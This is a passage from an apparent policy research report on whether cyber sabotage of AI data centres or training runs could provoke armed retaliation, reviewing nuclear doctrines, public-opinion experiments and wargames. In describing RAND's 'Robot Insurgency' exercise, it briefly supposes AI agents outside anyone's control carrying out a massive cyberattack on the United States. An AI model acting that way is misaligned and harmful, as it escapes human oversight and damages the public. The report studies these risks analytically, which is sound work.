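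Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), is more specific. It allows nuclear use after any action that affects critically important state or military infrastructure, if disabling that infrastructure would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. The condition does not specify a weapon, so a malware attack could meet it. An attack on an AI data centre would qualify only if those forces depended on the centre, which is the entanglement that Schneider warns about. A separate condition applies only to aggression with conventional weapons that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity, and the doctrine does not specify whether malware counts as a conventional weapon.

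France says its nuclear deterrent protects its vital interests against any form of state aggression, but it declines to define those interests. President Macron said in March 2026 that France's red lines "are not clear" and cannot be. Britain is also deliberately ambiguous about when it would use nuclear weapons. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, which formally rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack but allows any conventional response.

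### Data centres as critical infrastructure

The White House released the current US cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. Each of its six pillars resembles earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The fourth pillar calls for protecting critical infrastructure and names data centres alongside energy, hospitals, water utilities and telecommunications, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026). Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024.

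Critical infrastructure status has little direct effect on the threshold. An attack on critical infrastructure is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are grave enough, as with any other target. The American list also covers all data centres, whatever their use, and has no separate entry for AI training. But such lists do send a signal. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, write that the Obama administration designated sixteen critical sectors partly to show adversaries which civilian targets it wanted to protect. A state planning to sabotage an American training site should now assume that Washington would see the attack as more than a loss to one company.

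### Why the line stays vague

No government has published a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage as its threshold for an armed response. One reason is that rivals would then keep their attacks just below it. Uribe and colleagues ask whether a 24-hour blackout of an American city would be an armed attack if it led to one death, or if nobody died but the damage came to $100 million. A government that answered such questions would also have to enforce its threshold or lose credibility, and it may prefer to keep the option of doing nothing.

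Cold War strategists disagreed about whether vague threats deter. Herman Kahn thought that an adversary should know exactly what would follow a forbidden act, because uncertainty might tempt a gambler. Schelling replied that uncertainty is unavoidable and can still deter, because even a small chance of a terrible punishment may be enough. In the simplest version of that argument, an attacker holds back if the probability of punishment multiplied by the harm it would cause the attacker exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, that harm has to be more than ten times the gain.

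That works for nuclear weapons, whose use would be catastrophic for almost any attacker, but less well in cyberspace. Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyber conflict whom Uribe and colleagues cite, points out that a very heavy penalty for a single cyberattack would look disproportionate, so the attacker may not believe the threat. A threat to bomb a country for corrupting a commercial model has this weakness. Research on crime also suggests that making punishment more certain deters people better than making it more severe.

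Vague thresholds probably deter the worst attacks, since any state that blacked out a city would expect a severe response. They give much less guidance about an attack that sets a rival back a year and hurts nobody. A saboteur who relied on the German and Danish statements might decide that corrupting a model would fall below the threshold, then find that the victim counted economic losses, or counted the operation together with several earlier ones. The victim could also misjudge by keeping quiet about how much it valued its AI project, and suffer an attack that a clear warning would have prevented.

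Uribe and colleagues conclude that officials should work out their thresholds even if they never publish them. A government that had done so would be less likely to improvise in a crisis, but its rivals would still have to guess where its thresholds lie.

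## Does the public want less retaliation when the same damage is done by code?

Survey researchers can test whether people want less retaliation for a cyberattack by describing matched cyber and physical attacks to different random groups. In several such experiments, people were less supportive of using force after the cyberattack. The gap is usually modest, and part of it seems to come from doubt about who was responsible, which the victim's government can sometimes clear up.

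### One power plant, three weapons

Schneider and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, published the best-known test in 2019. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) describes the design. Each respondent read one of nine accounts of an attack on an American power plant, which varied the means (code, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon) and the result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to their article for the political science site Good Authority. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported air strikes in reply to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one.

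If the respondents were divided evenly, only about 120 people read each account, so the 13-point gap between code and conventional weapons has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. Kreps and Schneider report that the difference between cyber and physical attacks was statistically significant, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even when the damage was done by code, 42 per cent of respondents were ready to bomb the attacker.

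Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the gap. Respondents may have struggled to imagine a cyberattack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001, because none had happened. They may also have assumed the culprit would be hard to identify. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days after the attack, and there would be no explosions to frighten people.

If unfamiliarity causes the gap, it should shrink as people hear about more serious cyberattacks, whereas if the lack of explosions causes it, familiarity should make little difference. People do hear about such attacks. A week after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast, 85 per cent of Americans knew about it, according to a YouGov poll cited by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

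Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Schneider drew on the experiment in an essay on the Hoover Institution's website. She wrote that Americans see cyberattacks as closer to economic sanctions than to bombs, and that Russian cyberattacks were therefore unlikely to pull the United States or its allies into the war. That inference is reasonable for attacks that kill nobody, but harder to reconcile with the 42 per cent who wanted air strikes after the deadliest one.

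### A derailment and a theft

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, more explicitly separated the effect of the weapon from the effect of the deaths. They tested 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel, 1,848 of them in the main experiment in October 2018. Most participants watched a professionally made but fictional news bulletin about an attack on a railway, carrying the branding of a real broadcaster from their country. A control group watched nothing. In the lethal versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attack was a cyberattack in half of the bulletins and a conventional attack in the other half. Participants then rated, from one to six, their support for cyber strikes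 and missile strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets.

A deadly derailment produced as much support for retaliation when hackers caused it as when it was caused by conventional means. A bloodless theft produced less support when hackers committed it, about 0.4 points less than the conventional derailment. That gap is about as large as the effect of moving one or two steps on a seven-point political scale, where each step to the right raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

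Both research teams found that people respond more mildly to a cyberattack than to a physical attack that does the same damage. Shandler and colleagues found this only for attacks that killed nobody, while Kreps and Schneider found it even for an attack that killed thousands. The two studies also conflict on how Americans respond. In Shandler and colleagues' study, most of the variation came from British and Israeli participants, and Americans' support for retaliation hardly changed from one bulletin to another. The Americans in Kreps and Schneider's experiment responded differently depending on the weapon.

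Unexpectedly, people in the control group, who watched no bulletin, were as keen on retaliation as those who watched the conventional derailment. In a follow-up with 737 people, Shandler and colleagues found that participants who saw no bulletin had pictured an attack with many deaths. The clearer effect was therefore that a bulletin about a non-lethal cyberattack reduced support for retaliation, since the deadly bulletins did not raise it above the level among people who imagined an attack for themselves.

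That effect may not hold for sabotage, because stealing card details looks like ordinary crime, as Shandler and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment did not include a report of hackers burning out a substation without hurting anyone, which would be much closer to a serious attack on a data centre. The railway thieves also took only tens of millions of dollars, whereas Leal and Musgrave found that damage in the billions could provoke people as much as several deaths did. The public's threshold for retaliation may therefore depend partly on how severe the damage is, not only on whether anyone dies, and an attack on a large training site could cross it.

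Shandler and colleagues also asked why people want to retaliate. The bulletins made people both angrier and more anxious, but only anger helped to explain support for strikes. They estimated that the anger an attack provoked added about 0.10 points to support after cyberattacks and 0.11 after conventional ones. These effects are small, and because the researchers measured anger without varying it independently, something else could have affected both anger and support. The introduction to *Responding to Uncertainty* cites a different experiment from 2021 in which people's sense of threat also mattered. If anger is an important reason people support strikes, leaders have some control over the demand for force. Shandler and colleagues advise governments that want restraint to avoid inflaming public anger.

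### How much of the gap is doubt about the culprit?

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin reached a different answer. They varied the weapon and the damage, as others had, but they also varied covertness, by which they mean how certain the attribution was and when it came. Covertness affected support for retaliation most. Support was high whatever the scale of the attack, which is evidence against the effects-based view.

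Doubt about who carried out an attack could explain part of the gap in Kreps and Schneider's results. Someone who reads that hackers have hit a power plant may assume that nobody is sure who they were, while someone who reads about an air strike will assume that the attacker is known. Their answers would then differ because of a doubt that the researchers never mentioned. Hedgecock and Sukin reduced this problem by telling people how certain the attribution was.

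But doubt about who attacked cannot be the whole explanation. Shandler and colleagues told people that the hackers had not yet been identified, and people still wanted as much retaliation for the derailment as they did when conventional attackers caused it. Uncertainty may matter less once an attack has killed people, perhaps because angry people want someone punished before they know who is guilty.

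The experiments also measured different things. Kreps and Schneider's percentages are for air strikes. The scale that Shandler and colleagues used combines missiles with cyber strikes, so a participant who fully supported hacking back and completely opposed missiles would have scored 3.5, the middle of the scale. People can more easily support "retaliation" in general than a bombing campaign. Hedgecock and Sukin found high support at every level of damage, which might mean that the amount of damage does not matter, or that even their mildest attack was bad enough for most people to want some reply.

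Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, looked more closely at how certainty about the attacker affects support for retaliation. They gave 2,025 Americans a series of choices about cyberattacks that differed in several features at once, and estimated from the answers how much each feature mattered. People were less willing to support economic, diplomatic or military responses when it was less certain who was responsible. The size of the effect depended on the respondent's political party and on the suspect, with Americans more willing to give the benefit of the doubt to friendly countries than to rivals.

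This is only partly reassuring for a state planning secret sabotage. The states with the strongest motive to sabotage an American AI project are America's rivals, and Americans give them the least benefit of the doubt. The saboteur also can't control how long the doubt lasts. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, a 2017 experiment by Kreps and Das, found that Americans were more willing to retaliate when Democrats and Republicans agreed about who was responsible. A president who wanted to strike back could therefore show the evidence to leaders of both parties and then publish some of it, or could keep it secret and leave the public unsure if the aim was to avoid a war.

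Silent corruption of a training run might stay secret for a long time. If officials announced it months later with strong evidence, the earlier secrecy might do little to protect the attacker. None of the participants in these experiments waited months, so the results provide little evidence about whether anger fades during such a delay or grows when people learn that the sabotage had been going on all along.

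### When cadets choose the response

Sukin and Hedgecock have since put a similar problem to 735 future army officers, all cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy (*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, 2026). Each cadet read that attackers had crossed into Somalia and struck American forces there. The casualties were four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. Cadets chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

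Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from a covert weapon to an overt one, or from targeting a proxy to targeting its sponsor. By this definition, cadets escalated 40.7 per cent of the time after a cyberattack and 5.0 per cent of the time after an armed attack. The gap between these rates partly reflects the definition. A cadet who answered a cyberattack with an armed attack had escalated, even if the casualties were equal, but one who answered an armed attack by the Iranian army with an armed attack on Iran had not, because the list of responses contained nothing more severe.

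Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and checked their results against what cadets would have chosen at random. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 per cent escalated, when chance would give 29 per cent. The list of options therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

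For a saboteur worried about starting a war, the relevant measure of escalation is how often cadets chose armed force. About a third did so after a cyberattack. In Sukin and Hedgecock's regressions, a cyberattack raised the share of cadets choosing either a cyber or a physical operation by 5.7 percentage points compared with an armed attack, and the share choosing a cyber operation by 32.3 points. The share choosing a physical operation must therefore have fallen by about 27 points. By this measure, cyberattacks were considerably safer than armed attacks, although the same experiment found them more escalatory by a different measure.

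The attacker's identity made an even bigger difference to support for the most severe response, a physical attack on a state. That support fell by about 8 points when the attack was a cyberattack, and by about 21 when an Iranian-sponsored group carried it out instead of the Iranian army. Twenty-seven per cent of cadets wanted a physical attack on Iran when its army was responsible, compared with only 7 per cent when the sponsored group was, although 71 per cent of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. This suggests that denying involvement can protect a state even when most people don't believe the denial. Some cadets said that striking Iran could start a much larger conflict, while striking the group would still discourage further attacks.

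These results need some caution because cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and West Point teaches them about cyber operations and escalation. The cyber scenario is also odd because it leaves out how the attack injured people. Still, the results suggest that the firebreak between cyber and physical force is a tendency rather than a strict rule, if one in three future officers would answer a cyberattack with physical force.

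### Attacks on allies and acts of war

An attack on AI infrastructure might also hit an ally, or an American company's data centre in another country. In December 2022, researchers asked 1,424 Americans about a cyberattack on an ally, by Russia on Britain or by China on Japan. Some respondents read that more than a hundred people had died, and some read a reminder that the United States had promised to defend the ally. The researchers warned everyone that if the United States retaliated, the attacker might respond in kind, a risk that earlier surveys had usually left out.

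Average support on a six-point scale was 3.37 for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional military retaliation, a small but statistically significant difference. The reminder of the treaty commitment and the Russian scenario each increased support for cyber retaliation only. The deaths had no significant effect on support for either kind of retaliation, which fits poorly with the idea that a cyberattack becomes dangerous once it kills people. Americans may care less about foreign deaths, or the warning may have made them more cautious. A real president would hear such warnings too, so surveys that omit them probably overestimate how much force people would support in a crisis.

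The public looks much tougher in polls that only ask people to label an attack, not to choose a response. *Top NATO allies believe cyberattacks on hospitals are an act of war* (Miller, Nickel and Roussi) describes a 2026 POLITICO poll in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain. A majority agreed that a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids is an act of war, with the highest share in Canada, at 73 per cent. Respondents in all five countries also thought that sabotage of undersea cables or energy pipelines should count as one.

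People face no consequences for calling something an act of war, and they can do so without wanting to go to war. The question also did not compare a cyberattack with a bombing, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people treat the two differently. The answers do show that many people take an attack seriously because of the service it interrupts, even when nobody mentions deaths. A saboteur who cut the power to a data centre could provoke the same reaction if the outage spread to a nearby hospital or town.

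### Do leaders do what the public wants?

These findings affect the risk of war only if leaders pay attention to public opinion, and there is some reason to think they do. Shandler and colleagues write that scholars have slowly come to agree that public opinion has at least a measurable effect on decisions about sustained military operations. *Responding to Uncertainty* likewise cites research suggesting that public support can encourage governments to fight and that opposition can hold them back. By the same reasoning, Kreps and Schneider argued that rivals would not believe an American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, because Americans would consider such a response excessive.

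There is also evidence that leaders can do less than the public demands. Miller and colleagues contrast their poll with the restraint that NATO governments have shown after hostile acts short of war. Shandler and colleagues cite two cases that look more consistent with public opinion. In 2020, Israel said that it had stopped an attempt, reportedly by hackers linked to Iran, to add chlorine to its water supply. A few years earlier, the US Department of Homeland Security had reported that Russian hackers had reached the control rooms of American power plants. Neither government publicly made more than a muted military response. Shandler and colleagues take this as support for their theory, since nobody had died and so there was little demand for revenge. But both governments may have held back for reasons unrelated to voters, such as a fear of retaliation, and we can't tell from these cases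 which explanation is right.

Leaders can also satisfy the public with a weaker response than it seems to want. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they threaten force and then back down. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked participants to judge a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Even a minor cyberattack with little practical effect was enough to satisfy participants' expectation of a forceful response. A leader under pressure to bomb a saboteur could therefore order a small cyberattack, publicise it and avoid most of the political damage. This option would make restraint easier after a missile strike as well as after a cyberattack, although only 12 per cent of Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets answered an armed attack with a cyber operation.

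A small retaliatory cyberattack satisfies voters, but it does not restore a lost AI project or stop the saboteur from trying again. Leaders who thought the project was vital to national security could use force for those reasons, even if the public felt little anger. Low public demand for revenge removes one pressure for war, but it does not prevent a government from going to war. It may be especially weak protection here, because officials are likely to know far more than voters about what an AI project can do and how much its loss would matter.

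None of these experiments described an attack on an AI data centre, so it is unclear how people would classify one. They might see the corruption of a commercial model as similar to the credit card theft, since the victim is a company and there is no visible damage. But if a president told them the model was essential to national defence, they might react more like the respondents who read about the power plant. Governments that control the news have even more influence over how their citizens see an attack. Chinese leaders, for example, could hide successful sabotage more easily than an American president could, but they could also publicise it to build support for a war.

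## How do officials and experts respond to cyberattacks in wargames?

In a wargame, people play leaders in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Unlike most survey respondents, they usually have to persuade colleagues, choose among many responses and think about the enemy's next move. In most of the published games, players have been slow to answer a cyberattack with force. The main exception was a scenario in which a cyberattack by Iran killed thousands of Americans and the players were confident of beating Iran's forces.

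### Six games in which nobody replied

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Each game had 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve the crisis. The adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis varied between games. In every game, the adversary launched large cyberattacks, some with nuclear effects in an allied country, and the players' team chose not to respond to them. The organisers had told players who was responsible, so doubt about the culprit cannot explain their restraint. One player said that cyber was "different psychologically".

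Players were also reluctant to launch cyberattacks themselves. In five of the six games, they did so only after destructive conventional attacks, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to use cyber weapons. Some feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. Players behaved as though their own cyberattacks were more escalatory than conventional strikes, the reverse of the order on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder, yet they left the enemy's cyberattacks unanswered.

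Schneider suggests several explanations. The United States may be strong enough to absorb a cyberattack without responding. American officials may have extended the nuclear taboo to cyber weapons, partly through the influence of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Or an invisible, unfamiliar threat may not provoke the gut reaction that a physical one does. The first explanation gives no reason to expect restraint from a weaker country, but the last should apply to people everywhere.

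The crises in these games grew into armed conflict anyway, so a team that ignored a cyberattack was not necessarily showing restraint. It may have considered its conventional campaign a sufficient response. The games are therefore better evidence of whether cyberattacks worsen an existing conflict than of whether a government at peace would leave one unanswered.

In one game, by contrast, the leader of the players' team opened with cyberattacks on domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. Schneider attributes this to that player's appetite for risk. A real government's response to sabotage could depend just as heavily on its leader.

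### Cyber options as a way out

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano argue in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* that cyber operations tend to give states a way out of a crisis, drawing on simulations and on surveys of the public in three countries. In one simulation, 400 people, mostly politics students and members of the armed forces, read briefing papers about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and recommended a response. They were divided into four groups of 100, which differed in whether they could choose cyber operations as well as diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, and in whether they had reason to think that the rival was already using cyber operations. The table gives the number in each group whose first preference was to de-escalate.

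| | Rival seems to be using cyber operations | No sign of rival cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber options available** | 41 | 57 |
| **No cyber options** | 44 | 28 |

Only 20 of the 400 participants initially wanted to escalate. Having cyber options made participants much more inclined to de-escalate, but only when the rival did not seem to be using cyber operations. When the rival did seem to be using them, which is the relevant case for sabotage, having cyber options made almost no difference to participants' initial preference.

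Cyber options did affect the responses people chose. Among participants who suspected the rival of cyber operations, 48 of the 100 without cyber options picked a more escalatory set of responses than average, compared with 29 of the 100 who had them. That result depends on how the researchers scored each response. For example, they treated stealing individual soldiers' personal data as equivalent to a public show of force by ships and aircraft, but a real rival might see those very differently.

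Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, describe 394 rounds of a newer game, Tantalus, with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, saw any threats that other players had made about it, and could then change course. This let the researchers measure deterrence by counting the attacks that players planned and then abandoned because of a threat. Players preparing a cyberattack were as likely to back down as players preparing a conventional attack. But players made far fewer threats over possible cyberattacks, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable.

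Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting an effective tool. If real governments behave like these players, a government that never threatens to retaliate for sabotage of its AI project may still be willing to do so.

### Where players began to favour force

In July 2017 the Naval War College ran a game to find out how bad a cyberattack on infrastructure has to be before people treat it as a national security matter (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017, *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game*). About 125 players, including company executives and local, state and federal officials, ran a fictional country that closely resembled the United States. For each of the two days, the organisers prepared 33 cyberattacks across 14 infrastructure sectors, with effects ranging from lost data to physical damage, deaths and a nuclear release. They shuffled the order so that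 players would not be responding to a steady build-up. Players knew from the start that a hostile state was responsible for the attacks on the first day and an extremist group for those on the second.

*Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, an early account of the game by Schneider in War on the Rocks, reports that players all agreed in discussion that a single death would meet the threshold, but that no amount of economic damage clearly did. The attacks closed the banks and stock markets on both days, yet only 7 or 8 per cent of respondents to a survey afterwards classed the attacks on finance as national security incidents.

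Players' actions were milder than their words. Companies and local governments never requested retaliation after attacks that only affected data. Such requests made up 2 per cent of their actions after attacks that caused physical damage and 3 per cent after attacks that killed people. After deadly attacks, they mostly dealt with the problem internally, informed the public or asked for emergency help. According to War on the Rocks, they asked the Defense Department to retaliate three times, each after a major attack on the electricity or nuclear sector.

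Companies and mayors do not decide whether to go to war, so the federal players' behaviour matters more here. Players representing the Defense Department and Cyber Command proposed both conventional and cyber retaliation unprompted. The federal team also used conventional military power more on the first day, against the hostile state, than on the second. That state had no nuclear weapons and no conventional weapons that could reach the players' country, so attacking it carried little risk. Schneider and colleagues did not design the game to study federal decisions, and we cannot tell from it how severe an attack had to be before the federal team chose force.

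Players also cared about how far the damage spread. On the first day, attacks on the chemical industry killed six people and attacks on the energy sector killed four, but players were more likely to see the energy attacks as national security incidents because losing power disrupted every other sector. Information technology was among the five sectors they named most often that day, although the organisers had planned no physical damage or deaths there. This suggests that an attack on a data centre would alarm officials more if the site also ran services for hospitals, banks or airlines than if it only trained models.

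### Three deadly attacks on the United States

In September 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri. It reports the results of three games that used deadlier attacks. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the US cabinet. At the end of each game, the researchers asked them whether the United States was at war.

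| Attacker | Target | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grids in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | A water plant in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Players in the Iran game immediately called for military strikes. Their proposals included attacking Iran's nuclear facilities and the Revolutionary Guard and sinking the entire Iranian navy. Players in the Russia game considered sending an aircraft carrier or more troops to Europe and attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, but some objected even to moving forces. Players used the word "kinetic" 20 times in the Iran game, six times in the China game and twice in the Russia game.

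The vote in the China game is weaker evidence about cyberattacks than it seems, because China was also blockading Taiwan and had disrupted American military communications. Players mentioned Taiwan 50 times but Chicago only 11 times. Harding and colleagues report that players did not seem to think any one of the three hostile acts amounted to war on its own. If so, players would not have considered even the mass poisoning of an American city by hackers to be war without the crisis over Taiwan.

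The Iran game had the most deaths, the clearest culprit and the weakest enemy, and any of these could have caused the harsher response. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose another 30 to 40 games to separate the causes. They also assume that leaders would clearly see a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago as an act of war. That seems likely, but none of the games included a bomb, so the results cannot show how much milder the response to a cyberattack was.

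Some players wanted a response the public could see. One complained that if the government did anything cyber or covert, "Nobody's gonna know about it." A leader who needs a visible response cannot join in the mutual secrecy Carson describes. Officials may also overestimate the response voters need, since a minor cyberattack was enough for Shandler's participants.

Players had few cyber options. Those in intelligence roles said that preparing a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks. Borghard and Lonergan had warned that a government without a good cyber option might turn to military force sooner, but in the Russia game most players looked for smaller steps or wanted to wait for better evidence. They held back because they feared a third world war and were unsure who was responsible. Against Iran, where they had neither concern, players treated cyberattacks as an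 addition to military strikes.

The players also did not agree on what a proportionate response would be. *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding's testimony to a committee of Congress, quotes one player as saying that the United States should respond proportionately "as soon as we figure out what a proportional response is". When the player acting as director of the National Security Agency asked what would count as tit-for-tat in cyberspace, the player acting as energy secretary did not know. The players found deaths from a power cut especially hard to judge. One thought that the public would not accept a war without open violence, another replied that people had died, and a third pointed out that a blockade is an act of war even if it kills nobody.

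This confusion could favour a saboteur, since a government that cannot agree on a response may settle for a weak one. But the saboteur could not predict the response any better than the victim could. The confusion may also be temporary. Harding wants the United States to announce that it will treat any cyberattack that endangers life like any other attack on civilians, and that its response to an attack on critical infrastructure would probably include economic or military measures. She also wants it to respond to an adversary's overall pattern of behaviour rather than to each attack in isolation. A government with such a policy would be less likely to hesitate as the players did.

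### When the attacker trusts its weapon

A successful cyber operation can also lead to war by making the attacker bolder. The evidence comes from the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which 580 people played in 115 teams, in the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina and online. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

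The researchers varied whether each team had an exploit, a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether it had a vulnerability, which meant that the neighbour could hack its system. Some teams had both and some had neither. The briefings described the two in nearly the same words, as a hack that would probably work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

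No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with an exploit used them. This contradicts many theorists' expectation that vulnerable states will strike first, before they lose control of their weapons. Vulnerable players tended to reason that they could not rely on their own weapons and should stay out of a nuclear confrontation. Among players whose team had a vulnerability but no exploit, about 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

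The vulnerability was still dangerous, because some teams tried to work around it by automating nuclear launches or letting junior commanders decide whether to launch. One team ordered its commanders to launch if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or hacked the command system, so a hack would have started a nuclear war even if it killed nobody.

Teams with an exploit took greater risks. In the second scenario, nuclear weapons were used by 21 per cent of the teams that had only an exploit and 11 per cent of those that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. If the groups were about the same size, those figures represent roughly six teams and three, so the gap may be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for less drastic decisions. Nearly 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario. Of the teams with only an exploit, 45 per cent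 used it in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second.

Players trusted the exploit more than the briefing justified. Over 30 per cent of the teams that did not have one still included a hack of the neighbour's command system in their second plan. Players also saw hacking as fairly safe, because it was covert and the neighbour might not be able to prove who had done it. Yet they often combined it with more dangerous actions. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty of them relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four did not use hacking.

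So a government might choose a cyberattack because it seems less escalatory than an air strike, but then find that it makes an air strike more tempting. The risk is probably smaller for an AI project than for a nuclear arsenal, because the attacker is not trying to prevent an imminent launch. But the risk would remain if malware shut down a site's defences or emergency power and left the attacker a brief chance to destroy the rest of the site. The game could not test whether the neighbour would also have seen the cyberattack as the milder choice, because nobody played the neighbour and the teams never learned the results of their plans.

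### Exercises about AI

None of those games involved an attack on an AI project. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises come closer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, although experts disagree about the definition. In each two-hour exercise, a facilitator leads a discussion among 10 to 16 people, who respond to a crisis, usually as senior American officials.

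*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called *Two Moonshots*. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about the dangers of AI itself recommended action to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the dangers were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could make a crisis with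 China less stable.

A government has most reason to sabotage a rival's project if it believes that whoever reaches AGI first will keep the lead. A rival that shares this belief is also most likely to see the sabotage as an intolerable loss, so the conflict may not stay limited. Bypassing normal procedures would also leave less time for anyone to raise this risk.

"Countering China's progress" could mean anything from export controls to air strikes, and RAND's main findings do not distinguish between cyber and physical methods. The exercise also did not test retaliation. All the players represented the United States, and RAND had written both stages of the scenario in advance, so nobody would have had to decide how China should respond if a group had recommended sabotage.

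The other scenario, *Robot Insurgency*, did begin with a cyberattack, but the attack came from AI rather than targeting it. In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs in which a huge cyberattack hit the United States and the government could not establish who was behind it. At first, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. About a week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

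An attack on an AI project could create the same confusion. The developer of a corrupted model might blame its own training methods, a criminal group, the model itself or the wrong country.

### How much weight the games can bear

Many of these results rest on few decisions. The three CSIS games had 30 players in total, and players in the same room influence one another, so each game is closer to one observation than to ten. Even in the game with 580 players, 115 teams made the decisions.

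American institutions ran most of the games with mainly American players. In the cyber-nuclear game, 71 per cent of players were American. Some AI exercises are exceptions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. But the games provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to sabotage of a Chinese AI project, which is what an American planner would most need to know. Schneider suggests that American players held back because their country is so strong, which is a specific reason to doubt that others would do the same.

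Players also face no real consequences, such as deaths if they choose badly or losing office if they do nothing. This could make them more reckless than real leaders or less worried about an attack, so it is hard to know which way to correct the results. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* cites Schelling's observation that people can become so absorbed in a game that they start to treat it as real. Booth and Reddie add that without games there would often be no data, which is a good reason to run them but doesn't make any particular result trustworthy.

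The way organisers run a game can change what players do. In the 2017 game, attacks on the nuclear sector were among the most worrying to players on the first day but among the least worrying on the second, possibly because that day's nuclear attacks came late, when players were still busy with earlier attacks. Players also shared much less information on the second day because the organisers had taken away their gaming software. Schneider and colleagues warn that people who know they are in a cyber game will probably concentrate on cyber problems more than they would in a real crisis.

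A facilitator can also influence how players respond. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator may play the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting and draws out responses, and so helps decide which options get attention. CSIS asked players whether they were at war, which forced them to give a yes-or-no answer that a real president might avoid giving for weeks.

Wargames are more useful for learning how officials reason than for estimating how likely they are to use force. In the CSIS transcripts, officials argue over indirect deaths and over whether a response has to be visible, arguments that a survey would miss. But the games cannot establish the probability that a cyberattack on an AI site would lead to air strikes.

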